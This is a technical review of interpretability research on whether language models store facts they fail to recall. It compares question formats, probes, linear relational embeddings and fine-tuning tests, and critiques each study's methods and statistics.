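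*OLMES* recommends running both the cloze version and the lettered multiple-choice version of a test and keeping the better score, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* follows that rule. This rule is sensible for comparing finished models, but it can mislead in a series of checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint scores 35% on the cloze version and 25% on the lettered version, and the next scores 36% and 45%. The reported score rises from 35% to 45%, which looks like a large gain in knowledge, even though the cloze score rose by only one percentage point.

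### Switching off a fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues don't think that weak facts and unfamiliar formats explain everything. They looked inside finished models for components that matter for one fact in one format, for example for Paris in open questions. The candidates were attention heads and single neurons in the MLPs. A training procedure selected a set of them that met four demands as closely as possible:

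1. Switching the set off makes the model lose the answer.
2. When the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, copying in the set's activity from the normal prompt brings the answer back.
3. Neither step affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
4. The set is small.

They then tested each set on wordings and facts that they had not used in the search. The models were instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used facts that the model recalled well in every format.

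For official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying in the set's activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the scrambled name. The other models and relations gave similar results.

During the search, no component could belong to two sets for the same fact. When Elhelo and colleagues dropped this rule, two sets for the same fact still shared only 5% of their combined neurons on average, though random sets from the same layers shared 0.4%. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models store facts separately for different formats, at least in part.

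### Memorised text that questions can't reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied cases where a fact appears in the training text hundreds of times and the model still can't answer a question about it. They invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, much like the people in the biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used later. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography, which always gave the attributes in the same order: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work.

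The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model on these biographies for 540 passes, until it could predict the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, with answers, and tested it on questions about the other half. One question was "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" The model had been trained on the biographies of the second half but not on any questions about them.

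| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different words, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person in the same words, shuffled | 70% |
| Five per person in different words, shuffled | 96.6% |

A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed with single biographies. Most of the 9.7% came from dates of birth, which always appeared right after the name.

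Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to predict a person's employer from the model's hidden state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a classifier was right about 2% of the time until the last word before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached almost 100%. The model seems to have learned which employer follows a particular combination of birthday, university and degree, without linking Anya Briar Forger's name alone to Meta. When the model had been trained on five biographies per person, with varied wording and sentence order, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly soon after the name.

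Whether the model had stored the fact depends on the test. It could complete the original biography correctly, but it couldn't answer a question about the fact, and the employer couldn't be read from the hidden state over the name.

Two changes to the training greatly improved accuracy on questions about people with only one biography each. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%. They also tried adding varied biographies of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, and fine-tuning only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although that group's biographies had not changed. Probes suggested that the model now linked the original group's attributes to their names more directly. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrity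 biographies did not help.

An early checkpoint is unlikely to have this problem with the capital of France, which appears in many different sentences. The problem is more likely with facts that appear almost only in one fixed wording, such as those in a directory entry or a standard notice that many websites copy. The experiment is still an extreme case, because few passages in ordinary training text appear 540 times.

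### Separate stores or separate routes?

The experiments so far fit two explanations. A model may store (France, capital, Paris) separately for open questions and for multiple choice, or it may store the fact once and learn separate ways to retrieve it. If an early checkpoint can complete the sentence about France but can't answer the open question, then under the first explanation it still has to learn the fact for open questions, while under the second it has the fact and only has to learn how to retrieve it when asked an open question.

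Elhelo and colleagues consider the second reading and reject it. They argue that switching off a route for open questions should harm answers about every fact in that format, and that switching off a shared store for Paris should harm answers about Paris in every format. Switching off the sets of components they tested had neither effect.

That rules out the simplest kind of route for the components they found, but a shared store could still exist elsewhere in the model. The third requirement in their search penalises any component that matters for a fact in several formats. If some neurons stored Paris for all formats, switching them off would harm all formats, so the search would tend to leave them out. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that format-specific components exist, but little evidence about whether shared ones exist too.

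Copying in activity doesn't show whether a neuron stores the answer either. The activity comes from a normal run, so it contains whatever earlier parts of the model have computed. A neuron that only passes Paris along would help restore the answer just as well as one that stores it. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that a set which restores an answer may not fully encode the fact.

The model may still have a shared store with partly separate connections for individual facts. Elhelo and colleagues reply that a connection that works only for France and Paris already encodes the fact, so it makes no difference whether we call it storage or a route. That's a fair point about editing a finished model, but for an early checkpoint it still matters whether the model has to learn the whole fact again or only a missing connection.

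They also tested the idea of a shared store statistically. If the fact and the format contribute independently, a given format should shift the log probability of every right answer by the same amount. They rejected this at every checkpoint. In the final model, the particular combination of fact and format explained 23% of the variation, the fact alone 35%, the format alone 3%, and differences between wordings of the same question 39%.

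But a single store doesn't have to behave additively. Suppose one format gives a well-known capital a probability of 0.90 and a little-known one 0.20, while a harder format gives them 0.85 and 0.05. The drop in log probability is far bigger for the little-known capital, so the test would show an interaction. Yet a single stored strength for each capital could easily produce all four numbers, because probabilities can't go above 1. A change in order between formats would be stronger evidence against a single store, for example if Canberra were ahead of Paris in one format and well behind it in another. Elhelo and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

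The best evidence for a shared store, in which one copy of a fact serves several formats, comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained a model on varied biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of the people. It correctly answered 96.6% of questions about the others. Because the fine-tuning contained nothing about those people, the model must have drawn on what it had learned from the biographies. The models were small and the people were invented, so the result shows that a shared store is possible but doesn't establish that larger models always have one.

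*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides some supporting evidence from larger models, including the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that Elhelo and colleagues also used. The researchers changed the sport that a model associates with certain athletes by training it on sentences to complete, then tested it on the same athletes with multiple-choice questions. In one condition, they changed only the MLP layers where information about the sport builds up as the model processes the athlete's name. Those edits carried over to multiple choice better than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. We would expect this result if both formats use information from the same layers, but it doesn't prove that they use the same copy of a fact, since a layer could hold several.

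The better explanation seems to be that different forms of a question draw on largely the same stored knowledge through routes that form at different times, at least for facts that the training text states in many ways. This fits the success of the biographies and the fact that models learn to answer multiple-choice questions late. The components that Elhelo and colleagues found suggest that the routes are more specific to individual facts than one might assume.

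Fine-tuning early checkpoints would be a more direct test. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU and other tests to predict when models would be able to do them without fine-tuning. Researchers could do the same for capitals by training an early checkpoint to answer multiple-choice questions about half of the countries and then testing it on the rest. If it did well on the rest, it had already stored those facts but had not learned the question format. If it did badly, either the facts were missing or, as with the single biographies, the model had never linked them to the countries' names.

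### Asking the question backwards

Language models often can't use a learned fact in both directions, whereas a database can use the same entry to look up either the capital of France or the country whose capital is Paris. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Reversal Curse* when they fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

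This makes sense if recall works as Geva and colleagues describe. Training on the sentence teaches the model to add the film to the hidden state over Daphne Barrington's name, but not necessarily to add her name to the hidden state over the film's title. So even a store that all formats share may work in only one direction.

A model's training method affects how well it answers reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which learns by predicting the next word. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. They write that the problem persists even after training on trillions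 of tokens, because so many facts are rare. Questions about capitals should be less affected, since plenty of sentences mention Paris before France.

### Removing a fact in one format only

Developers who edit a model to remove or change a fact can be misled if they check the result with only one question format. After Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components a model uses for a fact in open questions, the model often failed open questions about that fact but could still pick the answer from a list.

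Asking the model to reason step by step restored some of the lost accuracy. For landmarks and their countries in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, switching off a format's own components reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Both readings predict this recovery, since a model that writes out its reasoning can reach the fact by another route or find another copy. However, switching off the components for a different format reduced accuracy more with reasoning than with direct answers.

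Guo and colleagues also retrained an edited model on the original answers for half of the facts they had changed, then tested it on the other half. If the original answers to that half returned too, the edit had probably hidden them rather than removed them. When they had edited the layers that build up the fact, the original answers came back more slowly or not at all.

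## How can a fact be shown to be stored when the answer is wrong?

Retraining can bring back facts that an edit has only hidden. When an unedited model answers wrongly, researchers need other evidence that it has stored the fact. They have used four tests, each with a different definition of "stored": how the model ranks the right answer against wrong ones, whether it gives the answer when prompted with a familiar passage, whether a probe can read the answer from the hidden state over the subject, and how fast the model learns the fact later.

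### Ranking the right answer above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model's hidden states separate right answers from wrong ones better than its outputs do. They scored many candidate answers to the same question instead of looking only at the one the model gives. Let $S(q,a)$ be the score of answer $a$ to question $q$, and pair every right candidate with every wrong one. The measure for one question is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

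$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(q, a_{\text{right}}) > S(q, a_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$K$ is the average of $K_q$ over different wordings of the question. Full knowledge, $K^*$, is 1 if $K = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so a single tie between a wrong answer and a right one makes $K^*$ 0.

The score can come from the model's outputs or from its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues used three output scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when prompted to judge it. Their internal score comes from a linear probe, which uses the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal score gives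 a clearly higher average $K$ than every output score.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B for three of the candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
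| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Pairs in the right order | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| $K$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

P(True) gets only one pair right because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie. With all six candidates the paper lists, the three scores give a $K$ of 0.375, 0.625 and 1. $K$ depends only on the order of the candidates, and the probe ranks the right answer first. But the probe gives that answer a probability below one half, so a correct/incorrect classifier based on the probe would have rejected it.

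Averaging a probe's scores for right answers can hide a bad ranking. *LUMOS* (2026) also trains a linear probe on questions paired with right and wrong answers, but it reports this average. If a probe gives Paris 0.80 and London 0.85 as the capital of France, the average is 0.80, which looks good, but $K$ is 0 because London ranks above Paris.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three finished, instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They left out capitals because there are only about 200, which makes them too easy to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

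In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher $K$ than the best output score. On average it was 40% higher, as 0.70 is to 0.50. The average gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) gave a higher $K$ than the other two output scores every time, and for Llama it came fairly close to the probe. So some knowledge that seems hidden when researchers look only at what a model writes can be detected by asking the model to judge an answer.

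### Answers that never came up in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Luck probably doesn't explain most of these cases, because wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1.

A second count in the same paper gives 7.2%, with the added condition that the model's probability of writing the true answer is below 0.01. That condition should exclude almost nothing, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. The two figures probably cover slightly different cases, and the 7.2% is more clearly defined.

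The probe can work even when the model can't produce "Volvo Buses", because the researchers put that answer in the input. It tests whether the model's computation treats the right answer differently from wrong ones, which, as with multiple choice, can require less knowledge than producing the answer. For an early checkpoint, a high $K$ would show that the weights hold something that favours Paris over London as an answer to this question, but not that the hidden state over "France" contains Paris before Paris appears in the input.

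The ranking has some practical use. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the true answer to the list, accuracy reached 32.0%.

### Bringing the answer out with a familiar passage

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that needs only a model's answers, so they could also use it on closed models. They wrote ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

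One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again. In one task, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, the same passage ends with a question about the bassist's name. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of the tasks. To succeed, it must get more than half of its gradable answers right out of eight attempts.

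To count as known, the fact must survive four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in a formal and a more natural wording. Writing $g(q)$ for the share of correct answers to $q$, the two definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one passage task}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all four questions}$$

The other four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the questions. Calderon and colleagues ran all ten on 13 finished models, with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate text before answering). They always measured encoding without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts.

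The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, these models still failed to recall 25% to 33% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 26% to 34% according to its results section. In the models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

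Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models mostly have trouble reaching facts, not storing them. The comparison exaggerates this, because one success is enough for a fact to count as encoded, while a single failure stops it from counting as known. Suppose a model passes every task with probability 0.9, independently and regardless of the passage. It then encodes

$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$$

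of the facts, but it knows only

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

About a third of the facts would look stored but out of reach, even though the passage made no difference. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the actual effect is smaller. A fairer test would compare answers to the direct question with and without the passage before it.

The rule may also partly explain why thinking recovers some facts. If the model misses only one of the four questions about a fact, one more correct answer makes that fact count as known, and such cases are probably more common among encoded facts.

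Other results make it hard to attribute everything to the definitions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth, but directly recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the direction of the original text and 74% when asked in reverse, but for most models the reverse questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. Formal versus natural wording had no significant effect.

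The smaller models are probably a better guide to early checkpoints. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version. By this test, most of the small model's wrong answers involved facts it had not encoded. Near-complete encoding in GPT-5 therefore doesn't imply that an early checkpoint stores many facts that it can't recall.

### Reading the true answer while the model repeats a false one

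The LRE gives another way to look behind a wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues used it to build what they call the attribute lens. They apply a relation's LRE to a hidden state $h$ and decode the result into words:

$$\text{lens}(h) = D(\beta W h + b)$$

The lens applies the LRE for capitals to the hidden state over "England" and shows which capital that state would lead to, regardless of what the model writes. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues' probe, it doesn't need London as an input.

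To test this, they used two kinds of prompt to make GPT-J give wrong answers. One kind stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the same sentence again and left it unfinished. The other stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. They ran 11,891 prompts of each kind and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject.

| Prompt | True object first in output | True object first in lens | In output's top three | In lens's top three |
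|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The lens often recovered the true object while the model was writing something else. With the repeated falsehood, the true object, such as London, was also among the model's top three output words in 41% of cases, so a researcher who looked beyond the first word would have found some of these facts without a lens.

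GPT-J would have answered all of these questions correctly without the misleading prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can stop the model from giving a fact that it can normally give. It doesn't show that the lens can find facts the model fails to give whatever the question format, which is the harder case for an early checkpoint. The lens also works only for relations with a good LRE, so it would miss the company CEOs that GPT-J can name.

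### Learning a half-known fact faster

If a model already holds part of a fact, it should need less training to learn the rest. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested this in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on term identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms. The identifier for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each of 800 terms, and counted it as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right.

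At the start, the model's most probable answer was right for only 22 terms. After 20 passes through the training data, it had learned about 72% of the terms. It needed 2.9 passes on average to learn a term with latent knowledge, compared with 11.4 for the others. Among the terms with latent knowledge, it needed an average of 1.0 pass when at least 10% of its sampled answers had been correct and 3.4 for the rest.

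Common terms could be both easier to sample correctly and easier to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often terms and identifiers appeared in medical articles and how many diseases experts had linked to each term. At any given point in training, an unlearned term with latent knowledge was still about 2.7 times as likely to be learned next as one without it (2.6 in the abstract). This figure is an average, because the advantage changed during training. The frequency figures are only estimates of what was in Llama's training text, so frequency could still explain some of the advantage.

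The test finds facts that the model considers too improbable to give as its answer, but not so improbable that they never appear in samples. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples, compared with 39% for an answer with a probability of 0.01. One would also expect the model to learn facts faster when they start with a higher probability. To reach 0.50, the log probability has to rise by 2.3 from a starting probability of 0.05, but by 8.5 from 0.0001. The output probabilities can therefore explain the result without assuming that the weights store anything more.

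The fine-tuning also had some effect on facts outside the training data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on others. Of 379 held-out terms that the model had got wrong, it got 22 right at some point, and nearly all of these were among the 40 or so for which it had latent knowledge.

This could mean that training on one set of codes helped the model reach others it had stored. But a right answer that is almost at the top can also get there by chance when the weights change, and each term had 20 opportunities to do so. The model also lost 24 of the 43 Gene Ontology codes it had known at the start.

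A sharper experiment would compare facts whose right answers start with the same low output probability. Suppose the probe from Gekhman and colleagues ranks the right answer first for only half of them. If the model then learned that half faster, the probe's rankings would contain useful information that the output probability doesn't.

### Hidden inside, or waiting for the right context?

Gekhman and colleagues argue that models hold knowledge that their outputs don't express. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may be enough to elicit such knowledge, because a model recalls a fact more easily when the prompt resembles the text it learned the fact from. In that case, someone with no access to the hidden states could still find the fact by writing a better prompt.

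The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since they used different facts and mostly different models. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge by comparison with every possible output score, but they could test only three, and they asked each question in one wording. Putting a Wikipedia passage before the same question would arguably give them a fourth score. If that score ranked the answers as well as the probe does, the knowledge would no longer count as hidden under their definition.

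*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) raises a related objection that doesn't depend on new context. In its controlled tests, a model judges whether something is valid, and the study compares the scores for "yes" and "no" before the model picks one. Suppose the model scores "yes" below "no" by 1 point for Paris and by 3 points for London. It answers "no" to both, but its scores still rank Paris above London. According to the study, most failures are of this kind, with the ranking nearly right but the cutoff between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place.

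The gap between the two scores gave a ranking accuracy of 0.887 to 0.980. A trained probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The study also reports that when models generate answers, ten surface features of the answer can match or beat a probe on new data, so it is unclear what the probe has learned.

Those controlled tests did not include questions about spouses or record labels, so the numbers may not carry over to facts. P(True) also compares two output scores, and it still fell short of the probe in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Even so, the small gap for Llama suggests that how much knowledge seems hidden depends heavily on how well the model can express a judgement when asked.

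The facts that never came up in 1,000 samples could be tested directly by putting a passage before each question, as Calderon and colleagues did. If the model then answered correctly, but not when the passage was about someone else, context would explain the earlier failure. If the probe still ranked the right answer first and no passage or judging prompt brought it out, the case for knowledge visible only in hidden states would be much stronger. Neither study ran this test on these facts. For now, context seems the safer explanation for much of the gap, because it requires only what the behavioural tests have already shown.

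### What the tests would need at an early checkpoint

All four studies that proposed these tests used finished models. Researchers have applied parts of these tests to checkpoints, including LREs, trained classifiers and the probability of the right answer, but that is different from testing whether a checkpoint stores facts that it gets wrong.

| Test | Counts as stored if | Access needed | Main need at an early checkpoint |
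|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ranking (Gekhman and colleagues) | A probe ranks right answers above wrong ones | Hidden states and marked answers | Enough correct answers to train the probe |
| Familiar passage (Calderon and colleagues) | The model gives the fact after a passage like its training text | Outputs | Passages that the checkpoint has already seen |
| Attribute lens (Hernandez and colleagues) | The LRE turns the subject's hidden state into the true object | Hidden states and weights | A working LRE for the relation |
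| Later learning (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi) | At least one sample is right, with faster learning as support | Outputs, and weights that can be trained | The same fine-tuning from every checkpoint |

The tests can disagree about the same fact. If a model has seen only one fixed biography per person, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, its facts about employers would pass the passage test, but a lens applied to the person's name would probably not detect them. "Volvo Buses" passes the ranking test but never came up in 1,000 samples, so it would almost certainly fail a test that draws only 50.

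Internal ranking would be the hardest method to apply to early checkpoints. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, though 1,000 worked nearly as well. If an early checkpoint answers 1% of questions correctly, collecting 1,000 correct answers would require about 100,000 questions. Training on all questions would avoid this problem, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that the probe might then learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question rather than which answer is right.

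The choice of wrong candidates also affects $K$. An early checkpoint asked to name someone's spouse may produce "the" or half a name, and almost any score can rank the true spouse above those. $K$ would then be high even if the model had not stored the fact, and it might even fall later as the wrong answers become more plausible. Using the same list of candidates at every checkpoint would prevent this.

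The output scores create a third difficulty. P(True) was always the best of them, but a base model may learn to judge statements very late, as OLMo-3-7B did. Suppose the probe gives a $K$ of 0.70 throughout, while the best output score rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when the model learns to judge answers. The gap would fall from 40% to 8%, as if the model had become able to express hidden facts, although it had only learned a question format.

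The lens needs less new work, because Merullo and colleagues have already computed LREs at eight checkpoints of OLMo. Misleading prompts wouldn't help much, since they only work on facts the checkpoint can already give. Researchers would have to apply the lens to questions the checkpoint gets wrong without a misleading prompt, and check that the lens gives Paris a higher probability for France than for other countries.

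For the learning test, researchers could fine-tune the same checkpoint on true capitals for some countries and on false ones, such as Lyon for France, for others of similar frequency. If the checkpoint learned the true pairs faster, it probably held some trace of them beforehand. The true and false cities would need to start with about the same output probability. Otherwise, the experiment would only measure the true cities' head start in probability.

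The passage test could work better on checkpoints than on the models that Calderon and colleagues used. They had to assume that those models had trained on Wikipedia, but with an open model, researchers can look up which pages it has trained on by a given step. A very early checkpoint may not be able to answer questions yet, but it has been trained to continue passages. Researchers could compare how well it completes facts from pages it has already trained on and from similar pages that come later in training. If it does equally well on both, either the passages contain enough clues to complete the facts or the checkpoint has learned the facts elsewhere. If it does much better on the earlier pages, it has stored something from them, even if it can't answer a question about it.

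## What else could make a probe succeed?

Suppose an LRE maps the hidden state for "France" to Paris at a checkpoint that names the wrong capital. The model may have stored the fact, but the LRE might produce Paris for every country, or the model might associate France with Paris without representing Paris as the capital. The examples in the prompt could also have contributed to the result. If the probe is a trained classifier, it might have learned the answer from its own training data. Researchers can test each explanation.

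### One answer for every musician

An early checkpoint may complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" and give the same answer for every other musician. If eight out of 20 musicians play the guitar, the checkpoint is right 40% of the time. A map with $W = 0$ and an offset that decodes to "guitar" would match all 20 of the checkpoint's answers, so its faithfulness would be 1.00 even though its output doesn't depend on the musician.

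This is the problem that led Merullo and colleagues to prefer causality. The causality score depends on edits computed from $W$, and if $W$ is zero, so is its pseudoinverse. The edit then changes nothing. At this checkpoint there isn't even a different answer to aim for, so nothing can be tested. A slightly later checkpoint might answer "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for the other 19. That allows 38 edits between musicians with different answers, 19 in each direction. Here is how the same constant map scores at both checkpoints:

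| Score of a map that always gives "guitar" | "Guitar" for all 20 | "Trumpet" for one |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Causality, counting every pair of musicians | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Causality, counting only pairs with different answers | Nothing to test | 0.00 |

In the middle row, 342 of the 380 possible edits at the later checkpoint aim at an answer the model already gives, so they count as successes without changing anything. Aiming at the true instruments doesn't solve this, because at the first checkpoint every edit towards a real guitarist would still succeed, for a score of 0.40. Causality is only better than faithfulness if researchers leave out edits whose target is already the model's answer, as Hernandez and colleagues do by defining the score as a change to a different object.

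Faithfulness is still useful next to a baseline. If $m$ is the share of subjects for which the model gives its most common answer, a corrected score is

$$\frac{\text{faithfulness} - m}{1 - m}$$

A map that always gives the most common answer has a corrected score of 0. Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.92 in OLMo-3-7B for landmarks and their continents. But Antarctica is the right answer for 74% of the landmarks. If the model gives that answer about as often, the corrected score is 0.69.

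### Few objects and shared first tokens

The correction matters even more for universities, where 59% of OLMo-3-7B's answers began with "University". The LRE's faithfulness for this relation was also 0.59. A map that produced "University" for everyone would have scored the same, so this score is no evidence that the LRE can distinguish one person's university from another's.

The word is so common because 29 of the 69 university names in the dataset start with it. Among mothers, 61% of distinct names share their first token with another name, as do 58% among fathers. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring the complete name. For a checkpoint that can't yet produce complete names, a simpler option is to leave out objects that share a first token.

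A small number of possible objects can also help an LRE. A first name hardly evokes a gender, but with only two possible answers, the LRE can often be right by elimination. By contrast, fathers have hundreds of possible names, and faithfulness for that relation was 7.5%, compared with 87.5% for capitals. But the number of objects can't explain most of the variation in faithfulness, which had a correlation of only 0.36 with the average number of subjects per object across 28 relations.

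The 87.5% for capitals is less solid than it looks. Rohweder and colleagues write that they scored all the subjects of each relation, including the eight whose answers were in the prompt and the eight used to compute the map. In a note to their results, they say that the capitals score rests on fewer than ten test items. The score could therefore be 21 countries out of 24 or seven out of eight, but either way it covers few countries that the method had not already used.

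Rohweder and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of layer and $\beta$ for each relation and kept the one that did best on the same subjects they used for scoring. A map that is right for 75% of countries in the long run would get at least seven out of eight right 37% of the time. With 36 attempts, even if many of them give similar results, a score of 87.5% isn't surprising. They acknowledge that these scores don't establish how well the maps do on new subjects. Choosing the settings on one half of the subjects and scoring the other half would fix this.

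### What a name brings to mind

Rohweder and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict an LRE's faithfulness without using the relation at all. They built a probe called the entity lens. It resembles the attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues, but where that one applies the LRE for a particular relation, the entity lens uses the neutral prompt "France is known for". It takes the average Jacobian over eight other countries in the same prompt and applies it to the difference between France and each of them:

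$$\text{lens}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(s - s_i)$$

Decoded into words, this gives a ranking of what distinguishes France from the others. The researchers then looked up where the model's own answer to a question, such as "Paris" for the capital, appeared in that ranking. A relation's score is

$$A = -\operatorname{median}\left(\log_{10} \text{rank}\right)$$

For capitals, $A$ was −0.85, so the model's answer typically ranked about 7th in the whole vocabulary. For fathers, $A$ was −3.71, which put the answer at about 5,100th.

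Across the 28 relations, this score correlated at 0.74 with the LRE's faithfulness. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers controlled for the number of subjects per object and how common the answer's tokens are. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries. In OLMo-3-7B, the lens also predicted faithfulness better than any frequency count they tried, the best of which reached 0.57.

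Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linearity is largely a property of the subject's representation, not of the relation. On this view, the LRE for capitals works because the hidden state over "France" makes Paris prominent before the prompt mentions a capital.

The evidence from other models is weaker but points the same way. The correlation ranged from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B it was 0.34 with the original prompt. Because that was low, the researchers tried other wordings, which gave correlations of up to 0.73. In three of the seven models, decoding the subject's hidden state directly worked as well or better. That doesn't count against their conclusion, because direct decoding doesn't use the relation either. But all of this evidence is correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that the LRE uses what the lens reads.

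If they are right, a good LRE result for France may show only that "France" strongly evokes Paris. Capitals are a poor test of whether the LRE captures more than this association, since the capital is often also the best-known city. Rohweder and colleagues' 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city make a harder test. On these, the LRE produced Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. The full model answered all three correctly, so the LRE was picking up a famous association while the model retrieved the fact.

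The entity lens could serve as a control at early checkpoints. If it ranks Paris as highly as the LRE for capitals does, the checkpoint links France with Paris, but there is no evidence yet that it stores Paris as the capital. For Australia, a researcher could check whether the LRE for capitals ranks Canberra above Sydney when the entity lens ranks Sydney higher.

### A probe that learns the answers itself

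Trained classifiers can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible labels. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. For example, "dog" might get the label for adverbs everywhere it appeared.

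The random labels say nothing about language, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, didn't reliably help.

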